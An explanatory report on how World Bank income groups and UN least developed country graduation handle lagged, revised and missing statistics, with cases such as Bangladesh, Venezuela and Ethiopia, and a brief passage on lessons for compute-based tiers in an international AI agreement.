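# Late, Revised and Missing Data in World Bank Income Groups and UN Least Developed Country Graduation, and the Lessons for AI Tiers

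## How the two lists work and what depends on them

The World Bank and the United Nations each classify countries by how poor they are. The Bank puts nearly every economy into one of four income groups and updates the groups every July. The UN keeps a list of least developed countries (LDCs), which a committee of experts reviews every three years. Other bodies use these classifications, so a country's place can determine what it pays for a loan or whether its clothing exports enter Europe duty-free. Both classifications rely on national statistics, which arrive late, change after publication and are sometimes missing.

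### The World Bank's income groups

The Bank has classified economies since 1987, when it covered 163 of them. The round of July 2026 covered 218, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). It uses one indicator, gross national income (GNI) per capita, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year at home and abroad, divided by the population. The Bank turns this into US dollars with its Atlas method, which smooths exchange rates over three years. Each 1 July it takes the figure for the previous calendar year and compares it with three lines. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) carries the lines in force since 1 July 2026:

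| Income group | GNI per capita in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High | more than $14,375 |

A single line separates each group from the next, so a country moves up and down at the same figure. The lines themselves shift every year, because the Bank adjusts them for inflation in China, Japan, the UK, the US and the euro area. Exchange rates against the dollar also enter the sum, and the lines can fall. In July 2025 the top of the low-income group went from $1,145 to $1,135. (The Bank's own note on that change has the lines moving up, but the table beneath it shows all three going down.)

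In July 2026 Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam rose to upper-middle income, Togo rose out of the low-income group, and no country fell. These classifications apply until the end of June 2027. The World Bank explains on its help pages that a country's group stays the same during that time even if its income estimate changes.

The World Bank describes its income groups as a tool of analysis, as in the title of its *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2025), and internally it uses them mainly to pool data for similar countries. But the groups have always had some connection with money. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* traces the original thresholds, from the late 1980s, to the Bank's lending policies at the time.

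The World Bank's lending categories are formally separate from its income groups. The International Development Association (IDA) lends cheaply to poor countries, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends on harder terms, and countries in the "Blend" category can borrow from both. The Bank assigns countries to these categories based on income, creditworthiness, debt and the quality of institutions. Still, according to the 2025 note, the income classification affects the Operational Guidelines that determine which arm a country may borrow from. The World Bank's *The World by Income and Region* reports that income groups played no part in lending decisions before fiscal year 2019. Since then, countries have faced a surcharge on IBRD loans once they have been above the high-income line for more than two consecutive years.

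Bodies outside the World Bank also use its income groups. Canada and the European Union offer lower tariffs to developing countries, and both remove a country from their schemes after it has stayed at upper-middle income for a number of years. The Development Assistance Committee, the group of donor governments that decides which countries can receive aid that counts as official development assistance, removes a country after three consecutive years above the high-income line. The Bank intends the classification to be analytical, but writes in *Understanding country income* (2025) that it affects eligibility for such aid and for concessional finance.

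### The UN list of least developed countries

The UN General Assembly created the least developed country (LDC) category in 1971 with 25 countries, and 28 more joined over the following decades. There were 45 in April 2024. São Tomé and Príncipe left that December and Laos left in November 2026, leaving 43. The *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), contains the rules and defines LDCs as low-income countries that suffer from the most severe impediments to sustainable development.

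The reviewing body is the Committee for Development Policy (CDP), 24 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General nominates them and the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN body to which they report, appoints them for three years. At each triennial review the CDP scores every UN member state in the developing regions on three criteria:

- Income is GNI per capita again, but averaged over three years.
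- The human assets index (HAI) measures health and education. It averages six indicators: deaths of children under five, stunting, maternal mortality, completion of lower secondary school, adult literacy, and the balance between girls and boys in completing lower secondary school. A high score is good.
- The economic and environmental vulnerability index (EVI) measures exposure to shocks. It averages eight indicators, among them the share of farming in the economy, remoteness, dependence on a few exports, the share of people in drylands or on low coasts, and the number of disaster victims. Here a high score is bad.

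The CDP converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100 and weights the indicators within each index equally. Afghanistan's six human-assets scores in 2024 ranged from 16.4 for adult literacy to 71.1 for child mortality, and their average is the country's HAI of 37.5.

UN DESA's *The Least Developed Country Category* (2024) gives the thresholds for the 2024 review and each LDC's scores. The table lists the thresholds beside four countries' results. The results for Laos come from The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries* (2026).

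| Criterion | To enter | To leave | Afghanistan | Angola | Bangladesh | Laos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, average 2020–2022 | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more | $437 | $2,027 | $2,684 | $2,503 |
| HAI | 60 or less | 66 or more | 37.5 | 55.2 | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| EVI | 36 or more | 32 or less | 46.8 | 38.5 | 21.9 | 29.8 |

To enter, a country must meet all three criteria at one review, and its government must agree. To leave, which the UN calls "graduation", it must meet two of the three at two reviews in a row, and its government has no veto. The CDP deliberately sets the thresholds for leaving harder than those for entry. A country can also graduate on income alone if its income is above $3,918, three times the ordinary line, and the CDP judges that the income will last. Angola did not qualify on the 2024 figures because it failed on human assets and vulnerability, and its income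 of $2,027, though well above the ordinary line, was far below $3,918.

Graduation goes through the CDP, ECOSOC and the General Assembly. In January of a review year, a subgroup of the CDP examines the preliminary data, and the full committee confirms the results in late February or early March. The first time a country meets the exit criteria, the CDP informs the government and asks for studies of how graduation would affect the country. If the country meets the criteria again three years later, the CDP can recommend graduation. ECOSOC usually endorses the recommendation in June or July. The General Assembly then passes a resolution that "takes note" of it and sets the graduation date, normally three years ahead, or up to five if the CDP recommends it. The Assembly can later extend this period. The whole procedure for entry takes less than a year, and the new status applies immediately.

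Laos left the UN's Least Developed Country list on 24 November 2026, eight years after it first met the criteria for graduation. The UN General Assembly approved its graduation in 2021 and gave it five years to prepare.

The UN list and the Bank's low-income group overlap only partly. Of the 45 LDCs in April 2024, the Bank classed 20 as lower-middle income and one as upper-middle. It classed Syria and North Korea as low-income for the year to June 2026, but neither was on the UN list at the 2024 review.

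### What a country loses on graduating

Trade preferences are usually the largest benefit of LDC status. Many countries admit LDC goods without duties or quotas, and some apply looser rules on where the product was made. Bangladesh, the largest LDC, has duty-free access under the LDC category in 38 countries and trade blocs, and 73% of its exports benefit from LDC preferences, according to Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* (2026). The newspaper puts the average tariff those exports would otherwise face at 12.5%. Facing the loss of these preferences, the country's new government wrote to the CDP for more time two days after taking power in February 2026, and the General Assembly later moved Bangladesh's graduation from November 2026 to November 2029.

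LDCs are also exempt from some World Trade Organization rules. Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* (2026) highlights the intellectual-property exemptions that matter to Bangladesh's drug makers. Some funds serve mainly LDCs, and some lenders reserve their best terms for them. The UN Development Programme has warned that Laos may get less favourable loans from Japan and South Korea and lose access to the LDC Fund, as The Thaiger's *Laos becomes first Southeast Asian nation to leave LDC list* (2026) reports. Smaller benefits include discounts on contributions to UN budgets and paid travel to UN meetings.

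Some benefits continue after a country graduates. Laos expects to keep most World Bank and UN assistance, and many of its goods will keep duty-free access to Asian markets under other agreements. Its garment makers, who sell to the European Union, are among the most exposed to graduation. The General Assembly asks trading partners to phase out their support measures. Some measures have a fixed transition period, but for others each provider decides how long an extension lasts.

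### Four ways for a figure to go wrong

Data lag is the time between the period a figure describes and the moment someone uses it. When the CDP met in March 2024, it used average income for 2020 to 2022, so even the newest year in the average had ended fourteen months earlier.

A revision is a change to a published figure for a past period. Jordan's Department of Statistics recently rebased its national accounts, rebuilding them with new surveys and better sources, and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than it had thought. That revision and 2.8% growth in 2025 moved Jordan to a different income group in July 2026.

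Data are missing when there is no usable figure. The World Bank classified Venezuela as upper-middle income until its fiscal year 2021, and still listed the country as unclassified for fiscal year 2026 because it lacked usable data.

A vintage is the version of a data series as it stood on a given date. In the vintage of 1 July 2024, Cabo Verde's income per person for 2023 was $4,280, which made it a lower-middle-income country. UN demographers then cut their estimate of its 2023 population by 12.8%. If total income stayed the same, this raises the 2023 figure to about $4,900, above the $4,515 limit for that group at the time. Cabo Verde's income group on the 2023 data therefore depends on which vintage is used.

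### A formula and a committee

The World Bank assigns income groups automatically from its income estimates, though its country economists use judgement when they review those estimates before publication. Sri Lanka narrowly crossed the threshold in July 2026, after an economic collapse in 2022, and moved up without anyone having to decide whether its recovery would last. Viet Nam, whose national income had grown by about 10% a year since 2021, moved up under the same rule.

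In the UN system, countries that meet the thresholds are considered for a recommendation but do not receive one automatically. Cameroon in 1997 and Ghana in 2000 met the criteria for entry, but the CDP judged their poor scores temporary and did not recommend adding them to the list. When deciding on graduation, the CDP also considers an assessment of the country's vulnerabilities and the likely effects of losing support, a further set of indicators that have no thresholds, and the government's views. If it doubts that the progress will last, it typically defers the decision to the next review.

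Anyone with the data can check the Bank's result in a minute, and a government that dislikes its group can dispute only the statistics. But the Bank's method has no way to discount a bad figure. The CDP can discount a bad figure or an unusually good year, but its process is slow, so its list is a weaker guide to a country's current figures. Bangladesh, for example, cleared all three thresholds by a wide margin in 2024 and will be an LDC until late 2029.

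The difference probably has much to do with when the consequences take effect. Little happens to a country on the 1 July when its income group changes, because those who tie funding to the groups add waiting periods. LDC status affects access to trade preferences more directly, so the UN has had to build caution into the decision itself.

The designers of an international AI agreement with tiers, in which states with more AI capability have heavier duties, would face a similar task. The natural measure is compute, the processing power of AI chips. They would have to choose a date, find a figure for every state, set thresholds, and decide what happens when a figure is late, wrong or missing. The Bank and the UN have done this publicly for decades with real money at stake, the Bank by formula and the UN by committee, so their rules are an unusually good source of precedents. The fit is imperfect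 because governments already compile income statistics for their own purposes, whereas a state may not want its chips counted. A fourteen-month lag is tolerable for national income but may not be for chips, because a state's stock of chips can change drastically in that time and national income seldom does.

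## Choosing the reference period and the cut-off date

Each round of classification needs a reference period, which is the year or years its figures describe, and a cut-off date, after which new data no longer affect the round. The World Bank uses the most recent full year available and sets its cut-off at 1 July. The CDP uses older figures, most of them averages, and a country leaves the list several years after the CDP's decision.

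### One year of income at the World Bank

The World Bank's income groups of July 2026 are based on income in 2025. *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2026) dates its figures "as of July 1st", after the usual clearance by country economists. It gives no earlier deadline, so in practice 1 July is the cut-off. If a statistics office publishes better figures on 2 July, the Bank does not use them in the classification until the following year.

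The data year, 2025, ended six months before the income groups took effect and 18 months before they lapse at the end of June 2027. A country earns its income over the whole year, so it is arguably fairer to count from the middle of 2025, which gives 12 and 24 months. Either way, the figures are recent by the standards of national accounts.

Because the World Bank publishes its income groups so quickly, some of the figures behind them are provisional. It describes them as the best available for 2025 and warns that they may change as countries publish final estimates. If it waited for firmer numbers, its groups would describe economies as they were at least a year earlier.

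Viet Nam's case shows how much the cut-off date can matter. In July 2025 the Bank put the country's 2024 income at $4,490 per person, and the lower-middle group ended at $4,495. The Bank rounds incomes to end in zero and thresholds to end in five, according to the World Bank's *How are the income group thresholds determined?*, so no country's income can equal a threshold. Viet Nam had therefore missed the upper-middle group by the smallest margin the rules allow. An upward revision of a quarter of one per cent before 1 July would have been enough to move it up. It moved up a year later, in 2026, with an income of $4,970.

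### The CDP's mixture of years

For the income criterion, the CDP uses income per person calculated by the UN's Statistics Division, not the Bank's country figures. The Division applies the Bank's Atlas method to its own national accounts database. The 2024 review averaged income over the three years to 2022, because the CDP meets about four months before even the Bank publishes income for the previous year.

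Income is the simplest of the three criteria. The HAI and the EVI together draw on 14 indicators, whose reference years differ widely. The table lists the reference years that UN DESA gives for the 2024 review. The last column gives the number of months from the end of the latest year covered to the CDP's meeting in March 2024.

| Indicator | Years used in the 2024 review | Age in months |
|---|---|---|
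| **Income per person** | average of 2020–2022 | 14 |
| **HAI:** child mortality | 2022 | 14 |
| Stunting | 2022 | 14 |
| Maternal mortality | 2020 | 38 |
| Completion of lower secondary school, and its gender balance | latest year within 2019–2023 | 2 to 50 |
| Adult literacy | latest year within 2018–2022 | 14 to 62 |
| **EVI:** share of farming in the economy | average of 2020–2022 | 14 |
| Remoteness | trade shares, average of 2020–2022 | 14 |
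| Export concentration | average of 2020–2022 | 14 |
| Instability of exports | 2003–2022 | 14 |
| Instability of farm output | 2001–2021 | 26 |
| People in drylands | climate 1993–2022, population 2022 | 14 |
| Disaster victims | average of 2008–2022 | 14 |
| People on low coasts | 2015, the last year in the dataset that UN DESA cites | 98 |

The CDP uses a five-year window for schooling and literacy because many countries do not produce these figures every year. It takes the newest figure in the window, or uses older estimates or other official sources if the window is empty. Two countries in the same review can therefore have literacy rates from years as far apart as 2018 and 2022, and an HAI score from the 2024 review combines data from different years.

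Counting from the end of the period also makes long averages look more recent than they are. By that count, the data on disaster victims are 14 months old, but the midpoint of the 15-year period they cover is July 2015, almost nine years before the meeting. For the 20-year measure of export instability, the gap is more than eleven years. If a country suffered badly before 2010 and has been lucky since, those earlier years still count in its score.

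How much the age of the data matters depends on how fast the indicator changes. The number of people living less than five metres above sea level changes slowly enough that a figure from 2015 probably does little harm, and distances to world markets do not change at all. The CDP wants vulnerability to reflect structural conditions rather than short-term fluctuations, so a long window suits its purpose. Old data are harder to justify for maternal mortality, because a health system can deteriorate within a year or two and the 2024 review could not have picked up any change after 2020.

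UN DESA's *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023) records the CDP's view that the scores are limited in capturing short-term changes, partly because they are meant to track longer-term progress and partly because official data come late.

### The age of Bangladesh's figures

The UN Committee for Development Policy (CDP) recommended Bangladesh for graduation in February 2021, using income data for 2017 to 2019. Its *Report on the twenty-third session* (2021) gives the average as $1,827, above the graduation threshold of $1,222. Bangladesh also met the thresholds for human assets, with a score of 75.4, and vulnerability, with a score of 27.2.

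Bangladesh was due to graduate in November 2026. The newest income data behind the recommendation were 14 months old when the CDP made it, and would have been six years and eleven months old at graduation. Measured from the middle of the three years, the data would have been about eight years and five months old. Bangladesh had also passed the 2018 review, as the two-review rule required. If that review followed the same pattern, its income data ended in 2016, almost ten years before the planned exit.

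Late statistics account for very little of this delay. Of the 83 months between the end of 2019 and November 2026, 14 passed before the CDP met, and the other 69 were taken up by endorsement by the UN's political bodies and the five years of preparation. Even if every statistics office reported instantly, the figures would still be almost six years old on the day of exit. Joining the list is much quicker. A country that joined after the 2024 review would have been assessed on income data no more than two years old.

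Old data are tolerable here because a country has years to prepare for graduation and the CDP reviews its case again in the meantime. Bangladesh cleared all three lines again at the 2024 review, and its income had risen from 50% above the line in 2021 to more than double the line. The data used in 2024 would have been three years and eleven months old at the planned exit. The delay to November 2029 adds three years to the age of the data from both reviews.

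### The review without 2020

The lag mattered most in the 2021 review, when the CDP had to judge countries during the pandemic on data that ended before it began. In a statement of 12 May 2020, quoted in Bomzan (2021, *UN*), the CDP announced that it would use the most recent data available at the end of 2020, that these would run to 2019, and that the scores would not show the effect of COVID-19. The full committee met from 22 to 26 February 2021.

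By then there was plenty of evidence of damage, but the scores reflected none of it. In December 2020 the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) had forecast that LDC economies would have their worst year in three decades, with income per person shrinking by 2.6% across the group and falling in at least 43 of the 47 countries then on the list.

Three days before the meeting the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Penang, published a paper asking the CDP to postpone its decisions. If the CDP insisted on going ahead, the group wanted nine years of preparation on top of the usual three. Kanth (2021), in *COVID-19*, sets out the case:

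- UNCTAD expected garment exports from LDCs to shrink by a fifth in 2020. Manufactures made up more than half of the goods that Bangladesh and Nepal exported, and the vulnerability index includes goods exports.
- The CDP meant to fill the gap with additional information, but the pandemic had also damaged the collection of statistics. Of national statistics offices, 96% had partly or fully stopped interviewing people face to face.
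- There were precedents for waiting. Vanuatu left the list 23 years after meeting the criteria for the second time, and the Maldives after 11.

The CDP went ahead, keeping the scores as they were and adding other evidence: a study of COVID-19 in the LDCs that ECOSOC had asked for, a new set of supplementary graduation indicators, country information from UN agencies, and consultations with the governments. The study found that the virus had spread less severely in LDCs than elsewhere, though the CDP acknowledged that poor data might partly explain this. The economic damage was much worse. Extreme poverty in LDCs had probably risen by 2.4 percentage points in 2020, to almost 39%. The CDP nevertheless judged that most countries already graduating, or being considered for a recommendation to graduate, ran little or no risk of falling back below the thresholds. It was more worried about countries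 that had not reached the thresholds or had only just passed them.

The CDP then recommended Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal for graduation, with five years to prepare instead of three, and promised to consider in 2024 whether they needed another three. It deferred two other countries whose figures qualified them. Myanmar met all three criteria, but the military had imposed a state of emergency on 1 February, three weeks before the meeting, and the CDP had not been able to assess the effects. Timor-Leste had met the criteria for the third time running, but the CDP doubted that its progress would last, because its oil and gas fields were running down and stunting was exceptionally common.

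Bomzan, writing for the Third World Network, criticized the result as a "flawed graduation assessment" and pointed out that the two extra years were fewer than the three the General Assembly had just given Angola.

The critics were probably wrong about the scores, because waiting a year for the 2020 income figures would very likely have produced the same three countries. The CDP would then have averaged income over 2018 to 2020. If 2017 was Bangladesh's poorest year of the original three, as steady growth implies, its 2020 income would have had to fall to about $12 per person to pull the new average below the $1,222 threshold. Laos had twice the income it needed. Nepal was already below the income threshold and qualified on human assets and vulnerability, which are designed to change slowly.

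The 2024 review, which included data from the pandemic years, supports this. All three countries still qualified. Nepal came closest to not qualifying, with income of $1,300, six dollars below the threshold, and a vulnerability score that had worsened from 24.7 to 29.7. Had that score risen above 32, Nepal would have met only one criterion. The pandemic may not explain the whole change, because in 2023 the CDP changed how it measures export concentration and disaster victims.

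The critics' argument was stronger for countries near the thresholds. Cambodia, the Comoros, Djibouti, Senegal and Zambia all met the criteria for the first time in 2021, and the CDP warned that some might fail in 2024. Zambia failed because its average income fell from $1,411 to $1,113, below a threshold that had risen to $1,306, and its human assets score alone was not enough. Zambia lost nothing, because meeting the criteria once only starts the process. If one review had been enough, the CDP could have recommended Zambia for graduation based on its income from before the pandemic.

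Better data would not have settled the remaining dispute, which was over preparation time. The CDP could learn from its study that Bangladesh would stay above the lines, but not how long exporters and tax officials would need to prepare after a global recession. With the delays to 2029, Bangladesh and Nepal will have had eight years, compared with the five that the CDP proposed and the twelve that the Third World Network wanted. Bangladesh's extension followed a request by a new government in 2026, so it is weak evidence about the decision in 2021.

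The CDP gave a reasonable answer on whether the countries qualified, but a less thorough one on whether they would be ready. In 2023 it confirmed that it would continue to consider estimates and other techniques before making recommendations, particularly after major shocks.

### Lines that move

A country's position depends on the line as well as on its own figure, and the lines have reference periods too. The Bank tries to keep its lines constant in real terms, so each year it adjusts them by the change in the SDR deflator, a measure of international inflation based on the special drawing right (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The deflator is a weighted average of price changes, converted into dollars, in the five economies whose currencies make up the SDR. The amount of each currency in one SDR determines its weight.

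The lines can fall because prices are converted into dollars. If euro-area prices rise by 2% in a year while the euro loses 5% against the dollar, those prices fall by about 3% in dollars. If the dollar gains enough against the other currencies, the average falls even though prices are rising everywhere. The World Bank attributes the fall in all three lines in July 2025 to the dollar's appreciation. The top of the lower-middle group went from $4,515 to $4,495, and the start of the high-income group went from $14,005 to $13,935.

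It makes sense to adjust the thresholds for the dollar's strength, because a stronger dollar also shrinks other countries' incomes when the Bank converts them. Fixed thresholds would then move countries into lower income groups solely because of the exchange rate. The Atlas method adjusts earlier years' exchange rates with the same deflator the Bank uses to update the thresholds, so incomes and thresholds are measured consistently.

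A year later the lines rose again by a little over 3%, and the top of the lower-middle group reached $4,635. Sri Lanka, at $4,670, was $35 above the new line and would have been $175 above the 2025 line.

The CDP sets its income line for joining the list by averaging the top of the Bank's low-income group over the same three years it uses to average a country's income. For the 2024 review, the Bank's lines for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were $1,045, $1,085 and $1,135, which average to $1,088. The line for leaving is always 20% higher.

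The incomes and the lines thus cover the same three years, which is sensible. If the CDP compared average income for 2020 to 2022 with the Bank's newest line, inflation would make every country look poorer than it was.

The threshold for graduating on income alone is a multiple of the ordinary income threshold, and the CDP sets that multiple by decision rather than by an index. The multiple was two in 2021, which put the threshold at $2,444, and the CDP raised it to three in 2023. Angola was above the threshold in 2021, with an average income of $3,207. By the 2024 review its average had dropped to $2,027, too low even under the old multiple.

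The CDP sets the thresholds for human assets and vulnerability differently. Until 2014 it reset them at each review, using the spread of scores in a reference group of countries whose membership changed. A country could improve and still fail to qualify for graduation because others had improved faster. Since 2014 the thresholds have been fixed at their 2012 levels so that, according to UN DESA, countries can qualify through their own progress, regardless of how others do. Fixed thresholds also prevent a late or faulty figure for one country from shifting the threshold for the rest.

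Fixed lines are difficult to compare scores against over time because the CDP keeps changing what it measures. In 2023 it changed the EVI and replaced school enrolment with school completion in the HAI, so an HAI score of 66 no longer represents quite the same achievement. The CDP reserves the right to adjust the lines when this happens, but that year it checked how scores were spread around them, found no real change and left them alone. The lines therefore still worked for the group as a whole, though the switch could have helped or hurt an individual country close to one.

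### What the 2027 review will use

UN DESA's published rules give the CDP's pattern of reference years but no calendar date for the cut-off. If the CDP followed its 2021 precedent, it would close its data at the end of 2026, in time for the subgroup's first look in January 2027. Income would then be the average for 2023 to 2025, making the 2027 review the first since the pandemic with neither 2020 nor 2021 in the income figure. Child mortality would come from 2025, maternal mortality from 2023 or 2024, and literacy from the newest year between 2021 and 2025.

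The income lines can already be calculated if the formula stays the same. The Bank's low-income lines for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are $1,145, $1,135 and $1,175, which average $1,152. A country would then need an income of about $1,382 to leave the list, or about $4,146 if it qualifies on income alone.

The CDP could still change its method, as it did the year before the 2024 review. It thinks exchange rates based on purchasing power, which allow for differences in what a dollar buys, are better than Atlas rates for comparing countries. According to UN DESA, it will consider switching once the World Bank uses them for its income groups, but in July 2026 the Bank was still using Atlas rates. Meanwhile, the CDP pays special attention to incomes converted at purchasing power rates before it recommends a country for graduation.

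## Classifying a country whose figures are missing

Some countries have no usable figure for the reference period because their statistics office has stopped publishing, a war has interrupted the surveys, or the figures cannot be converted reliably into dollars. The classifying body can then estimate the figure, put the country in a broad group without publishing a number, keep using the last known value, suspend the classification, or decline to decide. The World Bank has used broad groups, old values and suspension. The CDP relies on estimates, although in its early decades it sometimes could not reach a decision.

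These options differ in how wrong the result can be, and in whether a government can gain by withholding its figures.

### A group without a number

The World Bank handles missing data one country at a time, in short notes attached to its tables. The closest thing to a general rule comes from Our World in Data, which describes the Bank as able, but not required, to leave a country temporarily unclassified when it lacks recent income data.

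The World Bank lists North Korea as low-income, although the country publishes no national accounts and the Bank publishes no income per person for it. A rough estimate is enough because the Bank only has to know that income per person is below the line, now $1,175. If the true figure were $600, an estimate could be 90% too high and still give the right group. A rough estimate is not enough for a country near a line, because an error of a few dollars could change its group. Without a published number, outsiders cannot tell how near the line a country is.

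North Korea gains little by not reporting its figures. It is not on the UN list and is in none of the Bank's three lending categories, so hardly anything depends on its income group.

### Venezuela and the last known value

When the Venezuelan government stopped providing reliable economic data, the Bank at first classified the country by its 2013 income (Maldonado and Olivo, 2022, *Is Venezuela Still an Upper-Middle-Income Country?*). Venezuela stayed in the upper-middle-income group while its economy went through one of the largest collapses in Latin American history. By the end of the Bank's fiscal year 2021, in June 2021, the income figure was seven and a half years old.

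Carrying a value forward works for a year or two in a stable economy. The error grows with time and is worst in a collapse, which is also when a government has most reason to stop publishing. Because Venezuela's government stopped publishing, it avoided an official downgrade for years, but Venezuelans may have missed out on any concessions that other bodies reserve for poorer countries. The Bank had alternatives, since Maldonado and Olivo estimated income for 2015 to 2021 with three approaches, including the Atlas method and extrapolation.

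The Bank eventually suspended the classification, but sources disagree on when. By the Bank's own dates, the old classification ended with fiscal year 2021, which leaves the country without a group for five years. Our World in Data lists no group for the data years 2021 to 2024, a gap of four years starting in July 2022. Maldonado and Olivo, writing in December 2022, still describe the country as upper-middle in the 2022 classification, which fits the later date better.

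The World Bank classified Venezuela again in July 2026, as a lower-middle-income country, according to El Carabobeño's *Venezuela reaparece en el Banco Mundial como país de ingreso medio bajo* (2026). Its earlier upper-middle-income label had therefore become wrong at some point, but the new classification does not show when. The Bank kept Venezuela in the IBRD lending category while it was unclassified and still lists it there.

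In July 2026 the Bank also kept Argentina and Türkiye in the upper-middle-income group, although both countries have figures. It explained that the Atlas method has limitations for countries with persistently high inflation. *Chile y Uruguay son los únicos países de la región clasificados como*, an article in the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, reports the Bank's note and takes it as the reason Argentina did not drop a group. But the Bank may have been keeping the two countries out of the high-income group, because incomes converted into dollars come out too high if prices rise much faster than the currency loses value.

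Keeping a country in its old group assumes less than reusing its old income figure, because the Bank doesn't claim to know the country's current income. It is still a guess that nothing important has changed, and the Bank will have to repeat it each July for as long as inflation stays high.

### Ethiopia's year without a group

In July 2025 the Bank left Ethiopia unclassified for the first time since it began publishing the income groups in 1987. Venezuela was the only other unclassified country. Newspapers in Addis Ababa gave two explanations. Zekarias (2025) attributed the missing classification to income data that were incomplete or did not meet the Bank's criteria. Getachew (2025), in *WB Ethiopia office points to incongruences in parallel and official forex rates*, reported that the Bank had trouble calculating an average exchange rate.

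The two explanations are compatible. Ethiopia had an official exchange rate and a parallel one, at which people traded outside the official market. According to the World Bank, the gap between them was more than 100% before the government moved to market-determined rates in July 2024, then settled at around 15%, with occasional spikes. When a country has several exchange rates, the Bank converts its income with a composite of them, "provided necessary data are available", according to its July 2025 note.

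A hypothetical country shows why those data matter. Suppose its income per person is 60,000 in local currency, the official exchange rate is 50 to the dollar and the parallel rate is 100, and ignore the Atlas method's three-year averaging. At the official rate, income is $1,200, which is lower-middle income under the July 2025 thresholds. At the parallel rate it is $600, well within the low-income group. If only 6% of currency trading takes place at the parallel rate, the composite rate is 53 and income is about $1,130, just below the $1,135 threshold. To calculate the composite rate, the Bank would have to know how much currency is traded in each market, and dealers in a parallel market seldom report it.

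The choice of exchange rate can halve a country's income in dollars when the gap between rates is 100%, but lowers it by at most 13% when the gap is 15%. Ethiopia was close enough to the line for either gap to matter. UN DESA (2025) gives its average income for 2020 to 2022 as $1,008 in the CDP's 2024 review, about 11% below the Bank's 2025 line for the low-income group.

The suspension lasted one year. Ethiopia was back in the low-income group in July 2026, according to the American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). The counts in La Tercera's report add up to all 218 economies the Bank covers, so none is unclassified now. The Atlas average for 2025 still includes the 2023 and 2024 exchange rates, so the end of the large gap alone cannot have solved the problem. The Bank presumably found a way to treat the older rates.

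The World Bank said little about any of this in public. Its July 2025 note covers the four countries that changed groups and does not mention Ethiopia, whose "temporary status" appears in one sentence below the tables on the help page. In its announcement a year later, it explained six upward moves in some detail but not the return of Ethiopia or Venezuela.

Ethiopia's government does not seem to have gained from the missing classification. It had wanted to reach lower-middle income by 2025, and Zekarias reported the lack of a classification as a failure to meet that target, though an unclassified country's income could have been above or below the threshold.

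### What lenders and programmes did in the meantime

Getachew warned that the omission could affect Ethiopia's access to foreign finance. The Bank's own lending did not change, and Ethiopia remained an IDA country on the same terms. In December 2025, Addis News (2025) quoted the Bank as advising other agencies to keep treating Ethiopia as low-income. The Bank had in effect classified Ethiopia for everyone who uses the groups to allocate money, and left it unclassified only in its own tables. That was sensible, but the advice came to public notice five months after the suspension began.

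Other users of the groups had to find their own solution, and they chose differently:

- Trinity College Dublin's *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26* includes Ethiopia with a footnote saying that this is based on historical classifications. Venezuela is not on the list.
- Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *Low/Lower-Middle Income Economy Countries* (2025) has Ethiopia among the low-income economies in December 2025, without any comment.
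- The European Society for Medical Oncology put Venezuela in the upper-middle group from January 2026, in ESMO's *Developing Country List*. It also has Namibia there, which the Bank had moved down to lower-middle in July 2025.
- ACPE (2026), the US accreditor of pharmacy education, sorts countries into tiers A, B and C according to their income group. Ethiopia and Venezuela have no group in its table, and no tier either.

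The ACPE table is dated July 2026, but its groups match the Bank's 2025 list, so it still had the two blanks after the Bank had filled them.

Suspending a country's classification avoids a false label, but organisations that rely on the label must still decide how to treat the country. If they use the last known group, they keep applying a label that the Bank has stopped using. If they leave the country out, its people may lose a discount or a place because their government's statistics are deficient. Venezuela fared worse than Ethiopia because its last group was out of date, and these lists either repeated it or had no entry for the country.

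### How the CDP fills every cell

The CDP avoids suspension by using only indicators that are available for all developing countries, so it has all 15 figures (income and the 14 indicators of the two indices) for each country. However, the indices cannot include a measure that exists only for countries with good statistics, however relevant it is.

The CDP can take income figures from the UN Statistics Division, whose database covers every member state. For schooling and literacy, it can use figures from the five-year window and fall back on older or other official figures.

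International agencies fill gaps in data on child mortality, stunting and maternal mortality by fitting statistical models to the available surveys, censuses and registers. They use these models to estimate figures for the years between and after those records. Where a country has almost no records, the maternal mortality model relies on related data such as income and fertility.

Afghanistan is a hard case. The Taliban took power in August 2021, in the middle of the period that the 2024 review covered. UN DESA still gives a value for every indicator. These are the six behind its HAI:

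| Indicator | Value | Score | Supplied by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | 57.7 deaths per 1,000 births | 71.1 | UN inter-agency group | model |
| Stunting | 33.1% of children under five | 38.8 | UNICEF, WHO and World Bank | model |
| Maternal mortality | 620 deaths per 100,000 births | 48.5 | UN inter-agency group | model |
| Lower secondary completion | 31.3% | 23.6 | UNESCO | newest figure, 2019–2023, or a fallback |
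| Adult literacy | 37.3% | 16.4 | UNESCO | newest figure, 2018–2022, or a fallback |
| Girls' completion relative to boys' | 0.6 | 26.7 | UNESCO | newest figure, 2019–2023, or a fallback |

Several of the eight vulnerability indicators need little data from the Afghan government. The CDP's secretariat calculates remoteness and the share of people living in drylands itself. The research centre CIESIN supplies the share living on low-lying coasts, which for Afghanistan is zero. UN agencies provide the figures on exports, farm output and disaster victims.

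Only very large errors in Afghanistan's figures would change whether it meets the HAI criterion for graduation, which requires a score of at least 66. Its HAI is 37.5, and would rise to 64.2 even if its literacy and school completion scores were both 100. Ethiopia's HAI is 58.1. To reach 66 through literacy alone, it would need a literacy rate of about 87% instead of the 51.8% in the table.

Other countries have less room for error. In the 2024 review, Benin's income was $1,316, ten dollars above the graduation line, and its vulnerability score was 34.2, above the limit of 32. If Benin had recorded only a third as many disaster victims, its score would have been about 31.8 and it would have met two criteria, moving it towards losing its benefits.

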